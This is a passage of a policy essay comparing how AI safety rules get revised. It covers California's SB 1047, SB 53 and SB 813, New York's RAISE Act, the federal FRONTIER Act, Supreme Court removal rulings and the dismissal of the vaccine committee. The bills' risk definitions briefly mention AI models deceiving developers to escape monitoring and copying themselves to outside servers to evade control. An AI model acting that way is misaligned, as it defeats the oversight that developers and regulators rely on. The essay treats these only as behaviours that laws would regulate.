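| Senate Rules Committee | Two members, with no required background |

This mix suits the board's task because a machine-learning researcher can measure how much a model knows about pathogens, but a weapons expert can better judge whether that knowledge would help someone build a weapon. Members could not have a financial interest in a company the board regulated, which would have ruled out employees and shareholders of the largest developers, even for the industry seat.

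The bill protected the board less well against politicians. Members had to be free of outside influence and take instructions from nobody, yet each served "at the pleasure of the member's appointing authority", who could therefore dismiss them at any time. The governor appointed five members, enough for a simple majority, and the agency that drafted the regulations also answered to the governor. Although the bill formally divided power between the board and the agency, a determined governor could have controlled both, slowed mainly by the Senate's power to reject replacement members.

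An earlier draft, reproduced in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, gave the experts more power by having a new Frontier Model Division write the regulations under the board's direct supervision. In the final version, the legislature moved the drafting to the agency, and the board could approve or reject a new figure.

### The governor's objections

Gluck (2024) reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* that many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, opposed the bill. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's threshold. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where a system was used and whether it made critical decisions or handled sensitive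 data, so a large model would face strict standards even for basic tasks. He wrote that any framework had to keep pace with the technology and rest on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading.

The message mentions the board only in describing the bill and does not discuss the annual updates, which the legislature intended to keep the law current. But the updates would not have met his objection, because the agency could change only the compute threshold. It could not replace compute with a measure of actual risk. It also could not change the cost conditions, which rose with inflation, a limit that the law blog Inside Global Tech also pointed out. A dangerous model that cost $20 million to train would have stayed outside the law whatever the agency and the board decided.

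A narrow delegation like this one leaves the important choice with elected politicians, which is good for legitimacy. But experts can't fix the rule if the politicians chose the wrong measure. Supporters of SB 1047 could fairly reply that nobody had a better measure ready, since a developer can't test the risk of a model that doesn't exist yet.

On the day of the veto, Newsom also announced that he had enlisted leaders in the field to advise the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). They became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final report in June 2025. The legislature tried to act on that report through SB 53.

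### SB 53: advice once a year

SB 53 is much less demanding than its predecessor. It mainly requires developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk. Because developers write these frameworks themselves, the definitions are the part of the law that matters most for revision. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a "large frontier developer", which has the heavier duties, is a company that has trained one and has annual revenue above $500 million.

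For part of 2025, SB 53 would have let California's elected Attorney General change the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for a hearing on 11 September, lists the removal of that power among the amendments made "to address opposition concerns". The same amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped the independent audits that would have been required from 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

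The Department of Technology, a state department that mainly oversees government IT projects, got an advisory role instead, and only the legislature can revise the rules. According to the committee's summary of the provision, the department must assess recent evidence by 1 January 2027 and every year after, and advise the legislature in a report "whether and how to update" the three definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers.

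The advice covers more than SB 1047 delegated, since the department may recommend changing the revenue threshold as well as the compute threshold. But the legislature need not vote on a recommendation or explain why it ignored one. The only power SB 53 delegates is to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which may designate federal rules as compliant with SB 53 if they are at least as strict. No agency may change the 10²⁶ compute threshold itself.

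The committee presented the annual report as a way to keep the law responsive to new technology. Anthropic, which the law binds, supported the bill and contrasted its disclosure duties with the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates." Keeping the definitions with the legislature also fits the view that deciding whom a law burdens is a political choice. Members who vote for a lower threshold have to defend it to the companies and voters affected. The Senate gave its final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

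The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations objected to the revenue threshold. They argued that the law should consider a model's risk instead of its developer's size, since a small company can build a powerful model, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown. They quoted the governor's own Working Group, which had cautioned against generic thresholds based on company size. The associations represent large firms that would bear the law's duties, so they had an interest in making this argument, but the experts they quoted had no obvious interest in it.

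The legislature therefore already had expert advice about this definition, and it kept the revenue threshold at five times its earlier level. A majority was entitled to prefer sparing small firms, but the episode suggests that the department's annual report may have little effect, since it will give the same kind of advice to the same legislators.

### SB 813 and AB 1405: verifiers who choose their tests

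SB 813 changed several times before it passed. According to the successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the first version, from February 2025, would have had the Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI models. If somebody sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, unless the evidence showed otherwise. By January 2026, a state commission had replaced the Attorney General in the bill.

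Under the June 2026 version of SB 813, the commission would have had seven members. The governor would have chosen five of them from large and small AI businesses, academia, civil society and labour. The other two would have been the Attorney General and the president of the state accountancy board, or their designees. The commission would have written two sets of standards, a minimum for legal compliance and an advanced one for systems that went well beyond it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) records the arguments over this design, which are mostly about who should revise technical rules.

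- The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argued that technical requirements written into a statute may be obsolete before they apply, and that a standing body could keep updating them.
- Encode, another advocacy group, wanted the legislature to choose a meaningful share of the members so that no branch of government had undue influence. The author agreed to let the Speaker and the Senate Rules Committee appoint one member each.
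- The Chamber of Commerce doubted that any seven people could understand AI in medicine, finance, transport and cybersecurity well enough to set standards for all of them. It preferred established standards organisations, which convene thousands of specialists, and it asked whether the commission would have to follow the usual procedures of public notice, comment and judicial review.
- TechNet, a technology trade association, feared a patchwork of conflicting state standards.

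The Chamber was right that seven people would need help, but its alternative is slow because, by its own account, standards organisations take many years to develop consensus. The committee suggested having working groups draft individual standards for the commission, or giving the commission more staff. The bill's author also replaced the annual review of the standards with a "regular" one, so that the commission would not be constantly reviewing them as they multiplied.

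Lawmakers then removed the commission. The text Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a smaller job to the Government Operations Agency. By 1 January 2028, the agency must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organisations" (verifiers) and procedures for suspending them or ending their designation. It must review the criteria regularly and revise them as appropriate, after consulting working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

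The state no longer writes a safety standard for the verifiers to apply. Each verifier proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods in its application, and the agency decides whether it is competent and independent. After approval, the law does not require a verifier to ask permission before changing its methods. Once a year, it must summarise them for the agency and the legislature and report any changes to the information in its application. Private organisations therefore largely hold the power to revise the tests, while the agency controls which organisations may be verifiers.

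This avoids the need for a small commission to understand every field, because a verifier can specialise. It also removes some of what supporters had praised. The Omidyar Network's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan) Artificial intelligence* (2026), a letter from a philanthropic investment organisation, backed both bills in June. Its comments on SB 813 described an arrangement in which the state would set the desired outcomes for safety, privacy, security and accuracy, and accredited experts would check whether AI systems achieved them. The final law doesn't require anyone to set those outcomes. The agency will also need enough expertise to tell a good test from a bad one, but the law doesn't require it to hire any AI specialists.

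Verifiers are also at risk of capture by the companies they assess. A company may pay its verifier reasonable market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. But the company can hire a different verifier the next year, so a verifier that toughens its tests may lose clients to less strict competitors. The agency can end a verifier's designation for conflicts of interest or for conduct that casts doubt on its competence, but someone has to notice the problem first.

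SB 813 creates a supply of verifiers for something like Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets, but it does not require any developer to hire one. In a lawsuit, an audit counts only as relevant evidence and creates no presumption in the developer's favour. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, nevertheless called it a landmark in a statement from his office, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. He said that California was acting because Washington was unable or unwilling to.

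The companion law, AB 1405, governs people who audit AI systems for compliance with state law. According to the digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the same agency must open a public register of auditors by 1 January 2029, after which nobody may sell such audits without registering. The agency may adopt regulations reasonably necessary to carry out the law. The independence rules became looser in one respect as the bill progressed. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client within 12 months of an audit, while the final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit.

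### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a frontier law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It has much in common with SB 53, including safety frameworks and incident reports, and the version passed that June also used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. When the Assembly committee compared the two bills in September, it noted that the RAISE Act had no counterpart to the Department of Technology's recommendations, so the threshold would stay the same unless legislators decided on their own to change it.

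Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, including a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office would give New York a permanent staff that could notice an outdated threshold. Whether it could correct one depends on the wording of its rule-making power. A general power to make rules for carrying out a law, such as the power in AB 1405, lets an agency fill in details like forms and deadlines, but does not normally let it change a number set by the legislature. SB 1047 needed an explicit clause to let the agency's figure replace the statutory one. Without a similar clause, New York's office could only advise the legislature to amend the threshold, much as California's department does.

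### A dangerous model below the threshold

Suppose that researchers find a training method that needs a tenth of the usual compute, and that Congress has not overridden the state laws by 1 June 2027. On that day a company releases a model trained this way with 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The model can give expert help with building a biological weapon, an ability that would have taken 2 × 10²⁶ operations before. No frontier law covers it, because its training compute is a fifth of the 10²⁶ threshold.

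| Law | Who would have to act | When |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, if Newsom had signed it | The agency and then the board | By 1 January 2028, but the model would still be exempt because of its cost |
| SB 53 | The legislature, after a report due by 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 at the pace of SB 53 itself |
| SB 813 | A verifier, if the company hires one | After the agency designates verifiers, probably in 2028 |
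| RAISE Act, 2025 version | New York's legislature, unprompted | Late 2028, if it took as long as the original |

Lowering SB 1047's compute threshold would not have extended the bill to models that cost $100 million or less to train, even though its revision process looks fastest, with a new threshold due within seven months. If an operation costs p dollars, the bill would have covered a model only when its training compute exceeded both the threshold T and $100 million / p. At $1 per 10¹⁸ operations, $100 million buys 10²⁶ operations. If the agency had lowered T to 10²⁵ with the board's approval, the bill still would not have covered a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations for $20 million.

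Cheaper computing makes this worse. If the price halved, $100 million would buy 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and the cost condition would exempt even models well above the original threshold. The agency could therefore have released developers from the law by raising T, but it had almost no power to cover more newly trained models by lowering it. The legislature had told the agency to track danger but kept control of the cost condition, which would usually matter most in deciding which models were covered. The agency had a little more room with fine-tuned models, because at the price before halving, $10 million would buy 10²⁵ operations, a third of the original fine-tuning threshold.

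The SB 53 route would take 19 months if everyone waits for the report. The Department of Technology would recommend a lower figure by 1 January 2028, and a legislator would introduce a bill that month. SB 53 was introduced on 7 January 2025, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB53* (2025), and signed on 29 September. A bill that moved at the same pace would be signed by the end of September 2028 and, like most California laws, take effect the following 1 January, in 2029. This estimate may be optimistic, because SB 813 took more than 18 months to pass.

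Legislators could act sooner, however, by rewriting a bill already before them in the summer of 2027. They did this with SB 813 in the summer of 2026, removing the commission in the two months between the July hearing and the final vote. A law signed in autumn 2027 would apply from 1 January 2028, the same day as SB 1047's deadline, or earlier if it had an urgency clause. The same law could remove every obstacle. If the company has revenue of $50 million, lowering the compute threshold alone would require it only to publish a short transparency report and to report serious incidents. To make it publish a safety framework, the legislature would also have to lower the revenue threshold.

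The legislature needs a reason to act quickly, and SB 53 does little to supply one. It encourages developers to report serious incidents involving models below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but does not require it. A company whose models have all stayed below that threshold has no duties under the law, so a journalist or an outside researcher might be the first to alert the state to a danger.

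SB 813 has no compute threshold, so a verifier may test a model of any size and could find the danger sooner than the department or the legislature. The verifier could add a test for help with biological weapons as soon as it heard of the new method, and tell the agency about the change in its next annual report. But verification under SB 813 is voluntary, and a company that has just built a dangerous model for $20 million may not want to pay for it.

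## Bills before the US Congress: an agency, licensed verifiers, judges and expiry dates

A bill in the US House of Representatives would require the largest AI developers to undergo outside verification and would bar states such as California from enforcing their own frontier AI laws. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a much longer discussion draft they released in June.

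The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, has the same compute threshold as California's SB 53, 10²⁶ operations, and adds two tiers based on how much a developer has taken in and spent. A "large" developer has taken in more than $50 million over the past 36 months and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would have to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year to check that it follows the framework. A "very large" developer has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. It would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework is good enough.

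Most of the revision power would go to a new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security.

| What might need revising | Who could revise it | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, revenue and spending thresholds | Under secretary | Upwards only |
| Minimum requirements for safety frameworks | Under secretary | Public notice and comment; yearly review |
| Criteria for when a changed model needs a new report | Under secretary | Must fit the bill's own definition |
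| Tests that verifiers use | Each verifier | Under secretary approves the plan before licensing |
| Meaning of "catastrophic risk" and of acceptable mitigation | Congress | A new law |

### A threshold that can only rise

The under secretary "may by regulation increase" the thresholds, and nothing in the bill allows a decrease. In using this power, the under secretary must set each threshold at the level that best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leaves out the rest, taking account of advances in algorithms. As the compute needed for a dangerous ability falls, this standard would call for a lower threshold, but the under secretary could only keep 10²⁶ or raise it.

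A reasonable argument for the one-way limit is that it stops the agency from widening its own mission, since an official could release companies from duties but only Congress could impose duties on more companies. An earlier bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, would have left both kinds of change to Congress. The Commerce Department would have recommended changes to the compute definition every two years, much as California's Department of Technology now does.

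Under the FRONTIER Act, however, Congress would be the only body left that could cover smaller models. The bill bars states from imposing new duties on developers of AI models of any size about disclosing, auditing or reporting catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law as targets of the ban. The developer of a dangerous model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, like the one in the California example, would have no federal duties under the bill, and states could not add duties of these kinds.

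The threshold also limits the government's emergency power, because the secretary of commerce could suspend only frontier models. If the under secretary raised the threshold to 10²⁷ to spare some companies paperwork, the secretary could no longer suspend models between the old and new thresholds by emergency order.

The bill improves on the EU's arrangement in one respect. At least every two years, the under secretary would have to decide whether an increase in the threshold is warranted and publish the reasons either way. A new threshold would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication, giving companies time to plan.

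### An under secretary without an office

The under secretary's widest discretion would be over safety frameworks. The bill lists the topics a framework must cover, including how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities and secures its model weights, but leaves the minimum requirements to regulation. The under secretary could tighten or loosen those minimums after each yearly review.

That takes expertise, and *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out how little the bill provides for it. A single line in the definitions creates the post, which the secretary of commerce fills without the Senate confirmation that the department's other under secretaries need. The June draft gave similar work to an existing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with $100 million a year for three years and permission to pay technical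 experts above the normal federal scale. The FRONTIER Act includes neither the funding nor the pay provision, and the first three sets of regulations are due within 180 days.

The office would at least receive evidence that a rule needed changing. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, down from 15 days in the June draft. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, so the under secretary might learn of a problem before anyone was harmed.

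### Verifiers and the meaning of acceptable risk

As under SB 813, an applicant for a verifier's licence would submit a plan proposing its own tests and explaining how it would keep them up to date. The under secretary would approve or reject the plan, and could take advice from expert panels on particular risks. A licensed verifier would report on its client at least every six months. If the verifier learned something that undermined an earlier finding, it would have seven days to send a further report.

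Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organisation that backs independent verification, argues that a statute can't keep up with the technology, an argument also made in California. The Foundation for American Innovation likes that specialists would compete to assess developers, while the Commerce Department would set the licensing criteria and step in only when catastrophe is imminent.

Some of the bill's safeguards are stronger than California's. The under secretary would have to revoke a licence if new technology had made the verifier's methods obsolete. A verifier would also lose its licence if models it approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This would discourage verifiers from competing by being lenient, though only weakly if failures are rare. The Government Accountability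 Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry.

Developers would still choose their own verifier. People harmed by a model could sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence.

I think the harder problem is the standard that verifiers would apply. Mitigation is "acceptable" if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of each. Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $10 billion of benefits, puts the probability of an accident that kills 10,000 people at p, and values each life at $10 million. The expected harm is p × $100 billion, so the model passes if p is below 10%. The bill doesn't prescribe this arithmetic, and a verifier could give a catastrophe much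 more weight. Under the bill, a private organisation would choose that weight, subject to one official's approval, and so decide how much danger the public must accept.

A verifier's findings would have limited force. It could recommend corrective action, and the developer would have to reply within two weeks and publish a redacted version of the report. The bill sets no penalty for rejecting a recommendation, although the under secretary's regulations must cover when corrective action is mandatory. The verifier would have to refer a matter to the secretary only if it saw an imminent catastrophic risk, and would then have 72 hours to do so.

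### Suspending a model: the secretary or a judge

The secretary of commerce could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. Such an order would not change the rules for other developers, but it may specify safeguards that the developer must add, so a series of orders could substitute for revising the rules.

Suppose the secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March, on a preliminary judgement that the risk is imminent:

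1. The developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing inside the department.
2. The secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, so by 10 April.
3. The provisional order lapses on 15 April at the latest, 45 days after it began, unless a final order has replaced it.
4. A final order issued on 10 April runs for 90 days, to 9 July. The secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, each time with a new finding based on current facts.

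Except on constitutional claims, no court could review the suspension until the final order, about forty days in. The court could then overturn it only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, so a judge who merely disagreed about the danger would have to leave it in place. The secretary must consult the under secretary but doesn't need that official's agreement. A technical assessment is required only for a final order, and only if the secretary has already published methods for conducting such assessments. The decision therefore belongs to a cabinet politician advised by experts.

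The AI developer Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill that would require a judge's order to stop a model. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, only the Commerce Department could seek the order, and only from a federal judge in Washington. The danger would have to be foreseeable and near-term, involve more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

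The two bills differ mainly in whether a model stays on during a dispute. The FRONTIER Act keeps it off, while Anthropic's draft leaves it on until the department has persuaded a judge. If the danger is real, a delay could kill many people, whereas a mistaken suspension mostly costs money, so this comparison favours letting the secretary decide. Judges can act on an emergency request within days, but a judge without technical training would have to weigh the evidence of the department's experts against that of the company's, on a question that specialists may dispute.

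The argument for the judge is that politicians could capture the power to suspend. A secretary who answers to the president could threaten a company that had displeased the White House, and a 45-day suspension at the wrong moment could do a developer lasting damage. Anthropic would be subject to its own bill and has an interest in being hard to suspend. That is a reason to examine the argument carefully, but not to dismiss it.

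Anthropic's short list of dangers would also need revising if a new kind appeared. The FRONTIER Act's list is longer and includes chemical and nuclear weapons and crimes such as extortion that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. Baker Botts mention no official who could add to Anthropic's list. If there is none, each addition would take an act of Congress.

### Expiry dates

The June discussion draft contained a sunset clause. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the draft would have overridden state laws on how developers build AI models, but only for three years unless Congress renewed the override. The FRONTIER Act as introduced has no expiry date.

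An expiry date requires a law's supporters to win a vote to keep it. Normally a law stays in force until a majority agrees to change it, so people who like an outdated rule need only delay. Under the June draft, companies that wanted one national rule instead of many state ones would have had to return to Congress in the third year. Legislators could have demanded a lower compute threshold in exchange for renewal. Congress would have regained its power to revise the rules when it had a reason to use it, without having to trust an under secretary in the meantime.

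If Congress misses the date, the consequences depend on what expires. When an override of state law ends, states can act again. Companies may then face both state and federal duties, but the public keeps its protection. The states' rules might be out of date by then, because a legislature has little reason to keep updating a law it can't enforce. In 2030, for example, California could be enforcing a threshold set in 2025.

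An expiry date on the safety duties themselves would be more dangerous, because if Congress deadlocked, no federal rule would remain. In 1994 Congress banned certain semi-automatic weapons for ten years. The ban ended in September 2004 because Congress did not renew it, so its opponents never had to win a vote for repeal. An industry that disliked its safety duties would have the same advantage. Legislators can reduce the danger by keeping the old rule in force until they vote on a replacement, but that removes most of the pressure to vote.

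### What the Supreme Court allows

Three recent decisions affect how much revision power Congress can give to experts. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), opponents of a telephone subsidy argued that Congress had given away its power by letting the Federal Communications Commission decide how much companies must pay into it. The Supreme Court rejected that argument 6–3 because Congress had given the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The FRONTIER Act's instruction on thresholds would probably meet that test, as would a power to lower them. The one-way limit is therefore a political choice, which Congress could drop without much constitutional risk.

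For forty years, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even when the agency later changed its mind. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges decide for themselves what the statute means. Suppose the under secretary decided that a model that briefly copied itself to an outside server had been "evading control" of its developer, a phrase in the bill's definition of catastrophic risk. A court would settle the meaning, and the agency could not update it later as the technology changed. Where a law explicitly gives an agency discretion, though, courts mostly check that the agency stayed within its limits and gave good reasons. Congress can therefore still delegate the power to revise rules, but it has to do so explicitly.

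The decision with the largest consequences for expert bodies came on 29 June 2026 and concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The FTC has five members with seven-year terms, and its statute let the president dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump fired two of them because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued, and lower courts sided with her, relying on a 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*, which had upheld the same protection.

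In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six Supreme Court justices overruled the precedent. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, and that an agency uses this power when it writes binding rules, decides cases or sues on the government's behalf. In his view, anyone who uses the president's power must answer to him, so he must be able to dismiss them. Roberts argued that this supports democratic control, because voters know whom to blame when a single elected person is responsible. He also doubted that commissioners protected from dismissal had ever been above politics, and thought they often just became more obedient to Congress.

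Justice Sotomayor and two colleagues dissented, arguing that the ruling unsettles a practice going back to 1887 and that the Constitution contains no clause on dismissing officials (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). The same day, the Court left the Federal Reserve governors' protection from dismissal in place. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) calls this second ruling narrow. The Court based it on the central bank's distinct history, which an AI regulator does not share.

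If Congress created a national version of SB 1047's nine-member board, with power to approve binding thresholds, the ruling would almost certainly let the president dismiss members over their votes. It would matter less for the FRONTIER Act, which doesn't protect the under secretary from dismissal. An AI safety agency that a bill calls "independent" would be less independent of the president than the word suggests.

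The justices left Congress one way to keep experts independent, which is to create independent agencies that assist it with its own functions. The Court gives investigation and information as examples. A protected scientific body could therefore tell Congress each year what the threshold should be, as long as Congress made the decision. An advisory panel inside a department is more exposed, as the health secretary showed in 2025 by dismissing the government's vaccine committee. For now, an American expert body probably cannot have both secure independence and the power to revise a binding rule.

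The Congressional Research Service suggests some partial substitutes, such as requiring a quorum or a supermajority vote. These rules would work like a multi-key arrangement inside one agency. The president could fire a dissenter but would still lack the needed vote until the Senate confirmed a replacement. But these rules protect existing policy better than they help anyone change it, and a blocked agency would leave an outdated threshold in place.

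Delegated power is also hard to take back. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the majority but asked whether Congress would have granted agencies so much power had it known that presidents would control them. A president would probably veto a law that reduced this power, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto. Rost's condition that a legislature can recall its delegate is therefore much harder to meet in Washington than in Brussels, where the Parliament alone can revoke the Commission's power. The veto also strengthens the case for a sunset on delegated powers, since a president can't veto the expiry of a law. Presidential control of agencies gives Anthropic's proposal a merit that has little to do with technical skill, because a federal judge is one of the few remaining decision-makers whom the president can't dismiss.

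### After the midterms

None of these bills had become law by 1 December 2026. The sponsors had split the June draft along House committee lines because the whole text would have gone to as many as eight committees. Eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the Science Committee in July, but Saxena reports that none had reached a floor vote by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act was waiting for a hearing in the Energy and Commerce Committee, which Obernolte hoped would take place in November.

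The November 2026 elections gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Unfinished bills die when the new Congress meets in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Trahan was already rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. States could still adopt a lower threshold when Congress was slow to act, which would achieve much of what the June draft's sunset would, without the risk of a lapse.

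Her party can't pass a law alone. If every member votes, Democrats are 31 votes short of overriding a veto in the House and 11 short in the Senate. They also disagree about what to pass. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists proposals including a bill to pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public, and another to let the secretary of homeland security order shutdowns after certain catastrophic incidents. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI because they wanted to protect their own jurisdictions. A legislature that divides AI among so many committees will find it hard to revise its AI rules often.

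Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% of respondents called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined safety with local disputes over electricity and water, and did not cover who should write the rules.

Surveys on trust show no clear mandate for either expert or democratic bodies. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, about six in ten American adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and a similar share had little or none in companies to develop it responsibly. In another Pew survey, from late 2024, about three-quarters of adults had at least a fair amount of confidence that scientists act in the public's interest, far more than said the same of elected officials. This is some support for giving experts a larger role, but people can trust scientists to report the evidence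 honestly without wanting them to decide how much risk everyone else should bear.

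## The US vaccine committee: an expert panel replaced by the official who appoints it

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) is a panel of outside doctors and scientists. Since 1964 it has advised the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, on who should receive which vaccines. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members and began choosing new ones. The case is relevant to AI because any panel of scientists that revises AI safety rules will also need someone to appoint it. A lawsuit has put most of what happened on the public record.

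### How advice gained legal force

The committee votes on a recommendation, and the CDC's director decides whether to adopt it. Adopted recommendations become part of the national immunisation schedule. The director therefore holds the power to revise the schedule, and the committee only advises.

Congress gave the committee's advice much more weight by writing the committee into other laws. Federal judge Brian Murphy's *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) lists these laws. Private insurers must cover the vaccines the committee recommends at no cost to the patient. Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, and veterans' health benefits are also tied to its recommendations. Another programme buys vaccines for children according to a list the committee establishes. The schedule also affects who can be sued, because the federal compensation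 scheme for vaccine injuries covers only vaccines that the CDC recommends for routine use in children or pregnant women. PBS's *The Trump administration just updated rules for CDC's vaccine advisory panel* notes that states have long used the recommendations to decide which vaccines schoolchildren need.

This saves Congress from voting on every new vaccine. An AI law could work the same way if it imposed duties on "any model the scientific panel lists as dangerous". But this arrangement also makes the panel worth controlling, since whoever chooses its members can change what insurers must pay for without asking Congress.

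### From the dismissals to a shorter schedule

Kennedy made his first change without the committee, ordering the CDC on 27 May 2025 to stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines for pregnant women and healthy children. The agency carried out part of the order. On 9 June he dismissed the committee's 17 members, and two days later he announced the first replacements.

Choosing members had normally taken about two years. The CDC invited candidates through about 30 medical and public health organisations, applicants sent letters of recommendation and conflict-of-interest forms, and a steering committee reviewed them. Murphy acknowledged that the search for replacements might have begun before the dismissals, but Kennedy had held office only since February, so the search can't have lasted more than four months. Kennedy also removed representatives of medical societies from the working groups that study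 the evidence and draft recommendations, on the grounds that they were "special interest groups".

Medical groups later challenged three of the new committee's 2025 votes in court. The CDC had put each of them into effect:

| Meeting | Recommendation | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Use only flu vaccines without the preservative thimerosal | 5–1, with one abstention |
| September 2025 | Make COVID-19 vaccination an individual decision instead of a routine one | 12–0 |
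| December 2025 | Make hepatitis B vaccination, including the dose at birth, an individual decision if the mother tests negative | 8–3 |

The largest change came on 5 January 2026, when the CDC's acting director, Jim O'Neill, cut the number of routine childhood vaccinations from 17 to 11. President Trump had asked for a schedule closer to those of other rich countries, and the heads of three other health agencies recommended the new one. Nobody consulted the committee, although Kennedy had chosen all its members. Eight days later he appointed two more, both obstetricians, and called the committee "Americans' watchdog for vaccine safety and transparency", as Mahatole reported in *Health Secretary Kennedy appoints 2 new members to CDC's vaccine advisory panel*.

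Many doctors stopped following the official schedule. The American Academy of Pediatrics published its own, which covers 18 diseases. According to YubaNet, more than 12 national medical societies have endorsed it, and over 230 medical, public health, parent and labour groups support it. When the academy released an earlier version in August 2025, Kennedy warned that recommendations departing from the CDC's list "are not shielded from liability". California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance to issue their own vaccine advice. The attorneys general of 14 states sued in February 2026, and New York joined them that autumn.

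These reactions are a fair measure of lost legitimacy. The usual agency had changed the official schedule, which kept most of its legal force, but a large share of the people expected to apply it no longer thought it had been rightfully made.

### Was the old committee captured by industry?

Kennedy justified the dismissals by calling the committee a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas" (quoted in Tirrell and Christensen 2026, *CDC vaccine advisory committee meeting canceled for next week*). The worry about industry influence is reasonable, because people who know vaccines well have often run trials that manufacturers paid for, just as many people who understand frontier AI models have worked for the companies that build them. The CDC had also policed conflicts of interest badly. In 2009 the health department's inspector general reported that the agency had accepted incomplete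 disclosure forms from 97% of the outside advisers on its committees in 2007.

By 2025 the evidence of conflicts of interest was much weaker. Tirrell and Christensen note that the CDC vetted members carefully and required them to disclose industry ties. A study of the disclosures, published in *JAMA* two months after the dismissals, found that the share of members reporting a conflict had fallen from about 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. If one member in twenty has a conflict, the obvious remedy is for that member to sit out the vote. Kennedy instead dismissed everyone, without showing that each had done something wrong. His department then skipped the selection process meant to catch conflicts among the replacements.

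Aaron Siri, a lawyer allied with Kennedy, offers a different defence in *My Perspective on the ACIP Lawsuit*. He writes that the old members cared almost only about promoting vaccines and that some of the new ones brought a concern for safety. His complaint is more about shared opinions than money, and a committee whose candidates come largely through professional societies could well become too like-minded. But adding a few sceptical experts would have addressed that problem. According to Tirrell and Christensen, many of the replacements had expressed anti-vaccine views that echoed Kennedy's, so the new committee was at least as open to the charge of like-mindedness.

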